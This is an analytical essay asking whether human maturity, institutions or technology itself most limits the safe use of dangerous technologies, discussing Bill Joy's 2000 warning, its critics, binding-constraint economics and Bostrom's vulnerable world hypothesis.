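# Is human maturity, institutional design or technology itself the main limit on the safe use of powerful technologies?

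## Bill Joy's warning and the first replies

A few technologies can cause harm across a whole country or to all of humanity. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, and many researchers add engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence. Writers who ask what limits the safe use of such technologies tend to give one of three answers. Some point to human maturity, arguing that people are not yet wise or good enough for the power they hold. Others point to institutional design, arguing that people as they are could live safely with dangerous technologies under well-made rules. Others point to technology itself, arguing that an invention may be so easy to copy, or so much more useful for attack than for defence, that neither good people nor good rules could make it safe.

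An institution here means a lasting set of rules, formal or informal, with some means of getting people to follow them. Examples include a treaty with inspectors and the habit of hand washing in a hospital, which colleagues enforce by disapproval. An incentive is a gain or loss that follows from an action and gives a person or a state reason to take or avoid it. Many institutions work through incentives, as a law with fines does, but a rule can also remove an option altogether, for example by keeping a virus sample locked away. In a collective action problem, each party does best by taking an action that leaves all of them worse off when all take it. If two companies each skip a safety test for fear that the other will reach the market first, both sell a riskier product and neither gains a lead.

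Much of the present argument goes back to April 2000, when *Wired*, a magazine known for its enthusiasm about digital technology, printed a long warning by Bill Joy. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and the main designer of the Berkeley version of Unix, so readers could not easily dismiss him as hostile to technology.

### Joy's argument

Joy first tried out the idea in a short talk at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, published as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) gives the full version and traces his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines. Kurzweil's forthcoming book quoted a passage on how people might drift into letting machines make more and more decisions, because the machines'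 decisions turned out better, until everyone was too dependent on the machines to switch them off. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but still found the reasoning worth answering. Nobody in the passage sets out to surrender control, and Joy made a similar point about technology in general, that small advances, each sensible, add up to great power and great danger.

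Joy's own argument starts from self-replication. The products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the building of materials and devices atom by atom) and robotics can copy themselves, or might one day do so. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered virus spreads from host to host, so the damage can far exceed the scale of the original act. Joy took one of his two examples from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a contagious disease he has designed. The other was "gray goo", a scenario from the nanotechnology advocate Eric Drexler, in which tiny replicating machines crowd out living things and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

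Nuclear weapons required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activity. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require none of these. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, also from 2000, he argued that all three were becoming branches of computing, so the barrier to entry would fall and eventually disappear. Knowledge alone would then be enough, a danger for which Joy coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". A power that only states had held would pass to small groups and even individuals. Companies were doing the work for profit, rather than government laboratories, and this made secrecy and state control harder still. In Salon's *Killjoy*, an interview from the same spring, Joy counted seven differences from nuclear technology that made regulation more difficult.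 Besides self-replication, the commercial setting and cheap access, he named the speed of progress, the inability to recall a released organism, the blurred line between machines and life, and the difficulty of predicting any particular outcome.

Joy then looked for a defence and found none. Drexler had proposed an active shield of protective nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a shield could attack the biosphere itself, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would come too late, and that developing them would have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat, a premise that other writers dispute. He also doubted that escaping into space would help, because people would probably take their problems with them.

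Joy arrived at what he called relinquishment, giving up the development of certain technologies and the pursuit of certain knowledge, by ruling out the alternatives. His conclusion is therefore only as strong as his reasons for rejecting them, and some of those reasons now look weaker than others. He thought the breakthrough to Drexler's "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, would quite likely come within twenty years, but it had not come by the end of 2020. His reasoning about biology has held up better. In Huang's *How much do we need to know?* (2006), Joy pointed out that researchers who wanted to study the 1918 influenza virus could reconstruct it themselves, and that anyone could download the gene sequences of dangerous pathogens. Reconstructing a virus still took trained people and a well-equipped laboratory, so it was not yet within reach of the lone individual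 with a personal computer whom Joy feared.

### Wisdom, foresight and the capacity to decide

Halfway through his case for relinquishment, Joy wrote that he believed everyone would like shared values and morals to set humanity's course. "If we had gained more collective wisdom over the past few thousand years", he argued, a conversation to that end would be more practical and the new powers would be less troubling. Here he spoke for the first of the three answers, that human maturity is the main limit. He used the word "wisdom" where later writers speak of "maturity", as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, did in a 2026 essay.

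Both words cover several things. One is moral concern, or how much people care about those their actions may hurt, including strangers and later generations. Another is foresight, the ability to see where an action leads, together with the self-restraint to act accordingly. A third is the capacity of whole societies to reach a sensible joint decision and carry it out.

All three possible limits appear in Joy's essay, often within a page of each other. His account of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is mostly about foresight and restraint. The physicists began out of fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. After Germany surrendered, some of them felt that the work should perhaps stop, but it went on. Joy blamed momentum, since the first test was close at hand, and quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said that the bomb fell because "nobody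 had the courage or the foresight to say no." Joy did not portray these scientists as callous, and he described their horror after Hiroshima. His account of the attempts at international control shows failures in how countries decide together. On the plan that the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, Joy cited the writer Richard Rhodes, who suggested that Bernard Baruch, after whom the plan is named, had doomed it by insisting on conventional sanctions, and that Stalin's Soviet Union would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. Other efforts, Joy wrote, ran into American politics and internal distrust, or into distrust on the Soviet side.

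The distinction matters because each kind of maturity can exist without the others. A kind researcher may fail to see what a discovery makes possible, while a ruthless government may see it clearly. A country of kind and prudent citizens may still have no procedure for turning their wishes into policy, and two such countries may arm against each other because neither can trust the other's promises. A society's capacity to decide also overlaps with its institutions, since large societies decide through parliaments, courts and treaties. Someone who complains that humanity lacks this kind of maturity may therefore be complaining about institutions, so it is best to specify each time whether one means the maturity of people or of a society.

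Joy took his broader framing from the astronomer Carl Sagan, quoting at length from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined life arising on many planets, becoming intelligent and discovering science, which suddenly gives it the power to save or take lives on a vast scale. Each civilisation then enters a "time of perils". Some get through it by placing limits on what may be done, while others, "not so lucky or so prudent", perish. Philosophers have since used the phrase for the period in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent it. Sagan mentions rules, prudence and luck without ranking them, and later writers argue about how they should be ranked.

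### A remedy made of rules and conscience

Despite his remark about wisdom, Joy mostly proposed practical measures rather than moral improvement. He wanted a verification regime, a system for checking that nobody was secretly doing the forbidden work. He modelled it on arms control and cited as a precedent the American renunciation of biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 later made part of international law. The new regime would have to be far larger, with checks online as well as at physical sites. It would also be harder to run, because the same equipment and knowledge serve both medicine and weapons. Companies would have to open their work to inspectors, so Joy suggested new forms of intellectual property protection to make that bearable. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

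Inspectors cannot see everything, so Joy turned back to individual character. Scientists and engineers would need a strict code of conduct, like the Hippocratic oath that doctors take, and the courage to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it. Joy presented the oath as a way to verify compliance, which made individual virtue part of how the institution would work. He only then asked where a new ethical basis might come from. He found help in *Ethics for the New Millennium*, in which the Dalai Lama asks people to live with love and compassion and societies to develop a stronger sense of universal responsibility.

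The Register (2000), a technology news site, doubted that a verification regime like the one for biological weapons would work, though it found Joy's suggestion about intellectual property interesting. The moral half of his proposal has a gap too, because he did not explain how compassion would spread or how far it would have to. An oath kept by ninety-nine biologists in a hundred would help greatly against accidents and careless projects, but much less against someone like the bereaved biologist in Herbert's novel. By Joy's own reasoning, one such person could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

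### From missing mechanisms to the price of catastrophe

In the interviews that followed the essay, Joy spoke more and more about institutions. He told Walker that he would like society to look at the larger picture, "but we don't really have the mechanisms institutionally", and that people would have to develop new ones. He added that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture, so society's means of making policy and expressing some wisdom could not keep up. That figure is rhetorical and not based on measurement. He told Salon that he saw neither adequate mechanisms for restricting the new technologies nor the psychological desire to restrict them. He had few proposals yet. According to The Harvard Crimson, in May 2000 he stopped short of proposing a body to oversee technology, but thought that clearer laws, and perhaps an amendment to the Constitution, might be necessary.

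An expert group of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences considered the claim, which it credited to Joy and others, that existing legal, economic and social mechanisms for governing new technology were dangerously inadequate. Its members came from molecular biology, economics, philosophy, international relations and other fields, according to the Academy's *Governance of Innovation in the Biosciences*. The group ended by listing three subjects for study: malicious uses of biotechnology, accidents from benign uses, and the religious, cultural and social effects of advances in genetics.

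Joy also distinguished malice from accident in his interviews, but he was not consistent about which he feared more. He told Salon that he was worried about "crazy people" with the power to design diseases, not about commercial companies. But he told Walker that he was less concerned about a megalomaniac from a James Bond film than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result that nobody had foreseen. In the same conversation he described a collective action problem without using the term. He said that each person behaves reasonably towards the environment, but the sum of their behaviour is unacceptable. He thought the new technologies were more dire because a single actor could threaten everyone directly. These situations call for different rules. A rule that most people follow removes most of the harm when it comes from many small acts, but may leave most of the danger in place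 when one act is enough.

By 2003 Joy had turned to the failings of markets. In Reiss's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), he argued that companies invested heavily in risky fields because they would not have to pay for a catastrophe, and that risks left out of cost calculations were not dealt with. He wanted scientific communities to police themselves, with an oath and help from international organisations, rather than have the government take charge. Asked what would make scientists accept this, he answered, "Catastrophe." He added that some scientists wanted to publish the gene sequences of pathogens online, and that after one serious accident people would want to throw those scientists in jail.

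A year later, the New York Times' *Proceed With Caution* (2004) reported that Joy now thought businesses should have to insure themselves against catastrophe if they did research that their peers judged risky, and that science guilds should have the authority to limit access to dangerous ideas. Heron's *Bill Joy in NYT* adds that a guild could refuse to give a firm genetic information, that the cost of insurance could bankrupt the firm, and that the prospect of liability could scare off its investors. The better-known statement of the idea came in 2006, when Joy told Huang that society could "price catastrophe into the cost of doing business". Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, would estimate the danger of each product. Dangerous products would become expensive, and companies would withdraw the most expensive ones. Joy described the arrangement as less regulation and more accountability.

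Suppose that a line of research carries a one in ten thousand chance each year of an accident costing a trillion dollars. The expected loss is a hundred million dollars a year. A firm that will never pay this sum has no financial reason to consider it. If the firm must pay it as a premium, it will go ahead only when the research is worth more than that, and it will look for safer methods to lower the premium, even if nobody in the firm becomes a better person.

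Joy had recorded the main objection six years earlier, in an endnote to the *Wired* essay. He quoted David Forrest, who had considered making nanotechnology developers strictly liable for any harm and concluded that no developer could ever bear the cost of a destroyed biosphere, so in theory nobody should develop the technology at all. That would leave only government regulation, which Joy did not find comforting. Compulsory insurance has the same problem with the largest disasters, since no insurer could pay for the end of civilisation. Actuaries also rely on records of past losses, which do not exist for unprecedented disasters. Insurance suits business ventures that go wrong much better than it suits malicious individuals, because a person bent on revenge would not buy a policy.

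In 2006 Joy still wanted to limit individuals' access to pathogen sequences, and he still thought that defenders faced an impossible task if they had to anticipate every disease. Although he had dismissed defensive shields in 2000, his venture-capital firm had by then announced 200 million dollars for antivirals, vaccines, diagnostics and surveillance. He also told Huang that he did not expect humanity to become extinct within the century.

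### The reply from society

Most leaders of the technology industry politely treated the essay as hysterical pessimism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, took Joy's dangers more seriously, but argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. If they were inevitable, relinquishing them was never possible, however wise people might become.

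The reply that bears most directly on institutions came from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. They published *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) within weeks, and a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), the following year. Joy had written that humanity was heading into the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". *Don't Count Society Out* answered that the brakes existed and that Joy could not see them because he was looking only at technology, which Brown and Duguid called tunnel vision. They argued that technology and society evolve together. The printing press and the railway changed society, while governments, courts, markets, professional networks and protest movements shaped what became of them. On this account, a forecast that extrapolates technical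 progress and assumes nothing else changes will be wrong, whether it is optimistic or pessimistic.

Their favourite example was R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1940 he predicted that uranium would soon heat and light every home, that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power the family car, and that class, cities and nations would disappear as a result. He dismissed the remaining obstacles as "difficulties of detail". As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had only about a hundred. Technical problems were part of the reason, but so were cost, regulation, public protest and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, none of which anyone could have predicted from the physics.

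An older case is that of Thomas Malthus, who assumed that population, if unchecked, doubles every twenty-five years, while food production grows by a fixed amount over the same period. In two centuries, population would double eight times, growing 256-fold, while food production grew only ninefold. Brown and Duguid pointed out that world population actually rose about sixfold and food supply kept pace. This case supports their argument less neatly than Langer's does. Smaller families were a social change, but rising agricultural productivity did much to prevent the predicted shortage, and technology had a large share in that rise.

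Genetically modified food was the example closest to Joy's subject. In the late 1990s the industry had looked unstoppable. Soon afterwards, European campaigners created legal and regulatory obstacles, protesters in India attacked seed companies, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Buyers rejected whole loads of grain that contained traces of StarLink, a modified maize. Its maker had earned less than a million dollars from licensing it and faced costs in the hundreds of millions. This is good evidence that incentives can stop a rich and confident industry. But much of the pressure came after the product was already in the fields, and it worked on companies with customers, share prices and reputations to protect, which a small group building a pathogen in private would not have.

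On that harder case, Brown and Duguid also argued that nothing replicates on its own. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and artificial replicators would be fragile and dependent on special conditions. People can also change the environment a replicator relies on, as they do through hand washing, sanitary codes and the reporting of infectious diseases. Laboratories belong to networks whose members watch each other, which makes an escape less likely and easier to trace, and spreads the knowledge needed for a cure. This argument is weakest for people outside any network. In an endnote, Brown and Duguid conceded that people who cut themselves off, as Kaczynski did, can be a significant threat, though hardly one to society as a whole. Joy had already written that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. The central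 disagreement is therefore over how much one isolated person can do, which depends on the technology.

The two sides were closer on remedies than their tone suggests. Brown and Duguid treated the refusal of principled scientists as Joy's main answer and found it weak next to the threat. That criticism is fair when applied to the oath, but they overlooked the verification regime Joy also proposed. They called for "radically new institutions", built with as much energy as had gone into technology, but gave no design for them. They were encouraged by the early twentieth century, when Americans responded to industrial upheaval with antitrust law, the Red Cross and dozens of other institutions, and by the agencies that followed the atomic bomb. They also warned that exaggerated fear does harm. Malthus's arithmetic helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, and panic about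 technology could lead to the loss of civil liberties.

In both versions Brown and Duguid also made a separate claim about machines, which has proved wrong. They wrote that software agents were inept at anything that called for judgement, discretion or initiative, that talking computers avoided the real complexities of language, and that robots could not learn in any significant way. Computer science, in their view, was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old. Language models now converse fluently on nearly any subject, and software agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Brown and Duguid made the reverse of Langer's mistake by assuming that the limits of the technology of their day would last.

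Their argument about society does not depend on that claim, since laws, markets and professional habits affect capable machines as well as clumsy ones. It does depend on society having time to respond. Brown and Duguid thought that containing the threat would "probably for a good while" be easier than bringing about the catastrophe, partly because nanotechnology and robotics had so far to go. But institutions are often created late. The United States founded its Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, a year after Hiroshima, but did not create a separate nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, until 1974. Nuclear power allowed time for that kind of delay, but Joy feared that a self-replicating organism would not, because the first serious mistake might be impossible to correct.

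## What makes a constraint binding

A society can be short of wisdom, rules and protective technology at the same time, so showing that it lacks one of them does not show that this is the main limit. Optimization, the mathematics of finding the best result within given limits, makes the question more precise. A constraint is binding if relaxing it slightly would improve the best achievable result. Its shadow price is the improvement per unit of relaxation.

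A bakery has enough flour for 100 loaves a day and enough oven space for 150, and it earns a dollar on each loaf. Flour for one more loaf would add a dollar, so the shadow price of flour is a dollar per loaf. More oven space would add nothing, so its shadow price is zero, however old the oven is. Once the bakery has flour for 150 loaves, the oven becomes the binding constraint and more flour would add nothing. Likewise, the binding constraint on safety is the factor whose improvement would raise safety most while the others stay the same.

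### Growth diagnostics

Development economists turned this idea into a practical method. By the early 2000s, many poor countries had adopted standard packages of market reforms, with widely varying results. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued that governments have too little political capital to fix everything, so they should find the obstacle whose removal would do most for growth and start there.

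Their model describes an economy with many distortions. Each is a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who carry it out, such as the gap that a tax on investment creates. If u is welfare and τ_j is the size of distortion j, then

du/dτ_j = −λ_j + Σ_i λ_i × (change in gap i when τ_j changes)

Here λ_j is the shadow price, the direct gain in welfare from shrinking distortion j a little. It falls to zero when the distortion is gone. The sum covers side effects on other distorted activities, which can help or hurt. Suppose a country taxes imports of both steel and cars. Cutting the steel tax gives its factories cheaper steel, but it also encourages a protected car industry that is already too large to grow further, and the country may end up worse off.

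Nobody can list every distortion or work out every side effect, so Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco recommended targeting the distortion with the largest λ, which is often not the largest distortion. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but abolishing the tax will achieve little if businesses see nothing worth investing in.

Brazil and El Salvador both saved little and had poorly educated workforces, so a checklist would have led to much the same advice for each. But Brazil paid real overnight interest rates of over 30 percent in 1998, and its educated workers earned some of the highest premiums in Latin America. Banks in El Salvador had more money than local borrowers wanted. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment hardly changed. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a shortage of savings was holding back Brazil, while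 El Salvador lacked profitable projects.

Binding constraints also change over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002 suggested that its weak institutions had begun to matter more. Similarly, informal supervision of a dangerous technology may work for ten laboratories but fail for ten thousand.

### Four tests, applied to safety

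Foresight and trust between governments have no market price, so analysts need indirect evidence to judge whether a lack of either is the binding constraint. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) is a guide for practitioners on finding binding constraints from such evidence. Analysts have since drawn four tests from it, and each has a counterpart in technological safety.

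One test is whether the scarce factor has a high shadow price. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, estimate the price of skills from how much more workers earn for each additional year of schooling. For safety, an analyst could ask what governments concede in return for the right to inspect each other, what laboratories pay for reliable staff, or what hospitals pay for a better vaccine. A low price is harder to interpret. *Constraints Analysis*, a guide from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, explains that a factor binds only where supply is low and demand is strong. A country may have little lending because few people want to borrow. In safety, however, weak demand can be part of the problem. A company that will never bear the losses from a catastrophe may spend little on preventing one, as Joy pointed out, even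 if society badly needs the protection.

Another test is whether results change when the constraint does. For example, an analyst might compare accident rates before and after a new inspection rule, while staff and equipment stayed the same. The test can mislead when an attempt to relax a constraint fails to relax it. Santos and Hani note that schooling expanded greatly in Ghana while income per head stagnated, but they also cite evidence that much of the schooling in developing countries taught pupils very little. Likewise, if an ethics course leaves engineers' conduct unchanged, an analyst can't learn from it whether better conduct would prevent accidents. MCC adds that the test works poorly for factors that change slowly. This puts moral development, a lasting improvement in what people care about and how they act on it, at a disadvantage, because it has no clear starting date from which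 to measure its effects, as a new law or vaccine does.

Analysts also look for expensive or burdensome attempts to get around the constraint. Armed forces that require two officers to act together to launch a nuclear weapon pay for extra staff because they do not want to rely on one person's judgement. Governments spy on each other by satellite when they cannot send inspectors, and doctors isolate patients when they have no vaccine. Such evidence is ambiguous. The two-officer rule, for example, suggests that reliable individuals are scarce, but it also shows that a rule can replace some of the reliability.

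The last test is whether those who need the factor least do best. In *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, Hahn quotes Hausmann's example that camels thrive in the Sahara and hippopotamuses do not, which suggests that water limits animal life there. The equivalent for safety is to compare technologies that depend on a factor to different degrees. A lift with automatic brakes needs little care from its passengers, whereas a motorcycle needs a great deal from its rider. If machines that depend on careful users have much worse safety records than machines that do not, careful use is probably scarce, though the machines may also differ in other ways.

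Rodrik took the camels as a reason to doubt surveys that ask successful firms about their main problems, since these firms are the ones that have coped. Hahn replied that a camel would still worry about water. Interviews with laboratories that have never had an accident are open to the same doubt, and a disaster that nobody survived would leave no failures to study. The tests are therefore easiest to apply to technologies with a long history. MCC calls a constraint binding only when the evidence from the tests is clear and consistent, and it usually finds two or three binding constraints rather than one.

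### How the factors combine

Which factor to improve depends on how the factors combine as well as on the level of each. In an invented example, a society scores 0.6 for the maturity of its people, 0.3 for institutions and 0.5 for protective technology such as vaccines and safety locks, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety is the chance of getting through some period without a disaster. The table gives safety under three rules for combining the factors, followed by the gain in safety per unit of improvement in each factor. A gain of 0.30 means that raising the factor by 0.1 adds 0.03 to safety.

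| How the factors combine | Safety | Gain from institutions | Gain from technology | Gain from maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest factor decides | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| The factors multiply | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Each factor is an independent layer | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The rule in the top row goes back to Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which is about goods that a whole community shares. The economist Hal Varian illustrates it in *System Reliability and Free Riding* with a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point, so raising it anywhere else is wasted effort. In the numerical example, only improving institutions helps until they reach 0.5, when technology becomes an equal limit.

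Multiplying the three factors fits cases in which all of them have to work. A vaccination campaign needs a vaccine, an agency to distribute it and people responsible enough to take it. With technology at 0.6, institutions at 0.3 and maturity at 0.5, safety is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09. Each unit of improvement in one factor raises safety by the product of the other two. Improving institutions still helps most because they are the weakest factor, but improving either of the others helps too.

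The ranking reverses when any one factor can prevent a disaster alone. Conscience may keep a person from making a weapon, the police may catch someone whom conscience does not stop, and a vaccine may defeat an attack that the police miss. The chance that all three fail and a disaster happens is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.14, so safety is 0.86. Extra maturity helps only when the other two factors would have failed. That happens fairly often because institutions are so weak, so improving maturity, the strongest factor, now offers the largest gain.

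*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) applies the idea of layers to the worst disasters. People can prevent a catastrophe, respond before it becomes global, or be resilient enough for some of them to survive and rebuild. Each layer can avert extinction, and the paper usually recommends spending substantial sums on all three. The reference entry *Defense in depth* explains that when the chances of failure multiply, halving any one of them halves the total risk. In the example, halving 0.4, 0.7 or 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 0.14 to 0.07. So maturity comes first only if one compares equal steps on the scale from 0 to 1, because equal proportional cuts in failure reduce the risk by the same amount for all three factors.

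Real layers are rarely independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques for preventing harm from AI systems with seven ways they can fail. If all the techniques failed under the same conditions, using several would protect no better than using one. In the invented example, if the failures overlap as much as possible, safety drops from 0.86 to 0.6, the level of the best layer, maturity, on its own. Varian calls this case "best shot" and compares it to a city with several walls of which only the highest matters. Only improving maturity would then help.

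The factors can also change one another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI systems of any given ability for safety research before more capable ones replace them. An institution that slowed the race would therefore also improve protective technology. If every gain in institutions brings half as large a gain in technology, the total gain from institutions with independent layers is 0.20 plus half of 0.28, or 0.34, almost level with maturity. The sum in the growth model covers side effects of this kind.

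### Cost and speed

A large gain per unit is of little use if each unit is very expensive or takes centuries to produce. Suppose that, with independent layers, a decade of moral education raises maturity by 0.01, while the same effort spent on laws strengthens institutions by 0.10. The education adds 0.0035 to safety and the laws add 0.020, nearly six times as much, although maturity has the higher gain per unit. Cost matters in Varian's model too. If reliability depends on everyone's total effort, it is best for whoever has the lowest costs to do all the work. If reliability depends on the weakest link, everyone has to contribute equally, and a low-cost contributor cannot make up for the rest.

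The longer a society takes to remove a danger, the more likely a catastrophe becomes in the meantime. A society that faces a one percent chance of catastrophe each year has about a 13 percent chance of surviving for two hundred years, so a change in human character that took that long to remove the danger would probably come too late. If new rules halved the yearly risk after ten years, the chance of surviving the two centuries would rise to about 35 percent. Fast remedies can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who believes that only a change in character will finally solve the problem.

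This calculation assumes that the danger builds up with time. Other dangers come with each new technological step, no matter when people take it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of AI regulation, draws on this distinction and credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the danger lies in the step, postponing it leaves time for slower remedies. The value of a month's delay then depends on how much progress safety researchers make in that month, which is an unknown in the model.

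A factor can also improve steadily and still fall behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI companies. In the model, the level of AI capability that is safe rises at a fixed speed, which may represent progress in safety research or in institutional preparedness. AI capability can rise faster, and the risk of disaster grows with the gap between the two. The companies cannot speed up safety, so they can only change how fast they advance AI capability.

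### Causes and constraints

Something can cause danger without being a constraint that anyone can relax. Oxygen is a cause of every house fire, but fire inspectors check the wiring, which can be repaired. The physics of nuclear fission makes atomic bombs possible, and no government can change it. Geography is among the binding constraints in three of the country programmes that MCC tallies. A landlocked country cannot move to the coast, but its government can decide to build roads.

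The best remedy may therefore not address the cause directly. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, gives the example of a country that has enough savings but may still benefit from saving more, because this can lower the value of its currency and help its exporters. Similarly, a company may sell a dangerous product out of greed, but the cheapest way to stop it may be a law that makes it pay for injuries.

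Part of the disagreement between Joy and his critics disappears once the two questions are separated, because Joy could be right that a lack of collective wisdom makes new technology dangerous, and Brown and Duguid could still be right that people should work on new institutions. Anyone who argues that maturity should come first must also show that somebody can raise it in time, and that the same effort would achieve less elsewhere. Those who favor institutions must show something similar, since a treaty that no government will sign is no more achievable than a change in human nature. Which constraints can be relaxed also depends on who is asking, since the head of a laboratory can change its safety rules but not international law.

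### Can anyone measure safety?

Growth economists can agree to measure national income, but safety has no such common measure, which is a serious objection to the whole approach. Counting deaths per year makes road traffic look far more urgent than engineered diseases, while estimating the chance of human extinction does the reverse. The main limit on safety may therefore depend on which measure is used. The chance of extinction also can't be calculated from past cases, so researchers have to rely on models, extrapolation and expert judgement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues quote estimates ranging from 0.00003 to 5 percent for various scenarios of irreversible collapse.

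The factor scores are no more reliable, because a point of maturity isn't equivalent to a point of technology. Measuring maturity in units half as large would cut its gain per unit under independent layers from 0.35 to 0.175 and move it from first place to last.

The objection does not apply to comparisons that need no general scale. If deaths in one industry fall after a new rule while the workers and machines stay the same, the rule probably helped, however one weighs those deaths against the risk of extinction. One can also compare the cost of halving a particular risk by different means, since a halving is the same on any scale.

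Rodrik concedes that nobody can be sure of having found the right constraint. He argues that the method is still useful because anyone who recommends a reform assumes that some constraint binds, and others can then ask "what evidence can you adduce for it?" A wrong assumption can waste money, cause new problems and leave people tired of reform. Someone who would put moral education ahead of treaties should expect more conscientious people to cause far fewer disasters under the same rules, while someone who would start with treaties should expect the same people to act much more safely under better rules. If the technology itself is the main limit, neither change should make much difference.

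## Whether technology itself sets the limit

Some people who say that technology sets the limit mean that certain inventions would be so destructive and so easy to use that no realistic society could live with them, whatever its morals or laws. Better people and better rules would never help much against such inventions. Others mean that safety depends on protective knowledge that nobody has yet, such as a vaccine against an unknown virus or a reliable way to control a very capable AI system. In that case, better people and rules may help a great deal once researchers have found the missing knowledge.

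### A world with easy nuclear weapons

The best-known argument about easy misuse comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in which Bostrom imagines a different history of nuclear weapons. He starts from a real event in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if some glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

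The people in the story are no worse than the real ones. Szilard tries to persuade his colleagues to publish nothing, but he cannot convince them without explaining the danger, and every explanation spreads the secret. He recruits Einstein, and together they win over President Roosevelt. If the government then bans research in nuclear physics, it cannot say why, so the dismissed physicists and students speculate. Some guess correctly, and some of those want to impress a friend or show that the ban is pointless. Even if every American keeps quiet, scientists abroad make the same discovery. The government could try to remove the ingredients instead, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Bostrom expects that once a few cities had been destroyed, people would accept extreme measures, with paid informants, frequent police raids on homes and execution on the spot for possessing the materials.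 This is his optimistic version; in the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

In reality, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom's hypothetical history differs from the real one only in its physics, so worse people or weaker governments cannot explain its different outcome.

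Bostrom thinks that if five semi-skilled people could build a single bomb of a few kilotons with a year's work, most cities might well survive, although a rich terrorist organisation would be a much greater threat than it is now. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Both projects take the same skill and work, but one success does far more damage in the second case.

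### Cause or constraint

The story shows that technology can cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen, but it is less clear that technology would be the main limit. Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", his name for a world with weak preventive policing, weak global governance and widely varying human motives. He thinks that states able to watch everyone closely enough could survive many technologies of this kind. The physics would then be a background condition, like the oxygen in a house fire, and weak policing would be the fault that can be repaired, like the wiring.

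But the repair would require policing that almost never fails. Suppose that a thousand people a year try to destroy a city. Police who stop 80 percent of them would leave two hundred cities in ruins, and police who stop 90 percent would leave a hundred. The improvement would save many lives but would not save civilisation. Bostrom warns that states might need this level of policing and surveillance before the technology is invented, because starting afterwards could be too late. He acknowledges that such surveillance could have very serious drawbacks but says almost nothing about them. Anyone who thinks that no free society could or should go so far will conclude that technology would set the limit in practice, while someone willing to accept the surveillance will say that institutions would.

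Both physics and institutions limit access to real nuclear weapons. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity equal to a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000, whereas the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, so energy is not what makes a bomb expensive. Design may not be a great obstacle either. Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. The main obstacle left is fissile material, which is hard to make and which governments control. Guards and inspectors can restrict access to a scarce material, but not to one as common as glass. The same institution may therefore work well with one technology and hardly at all with another.

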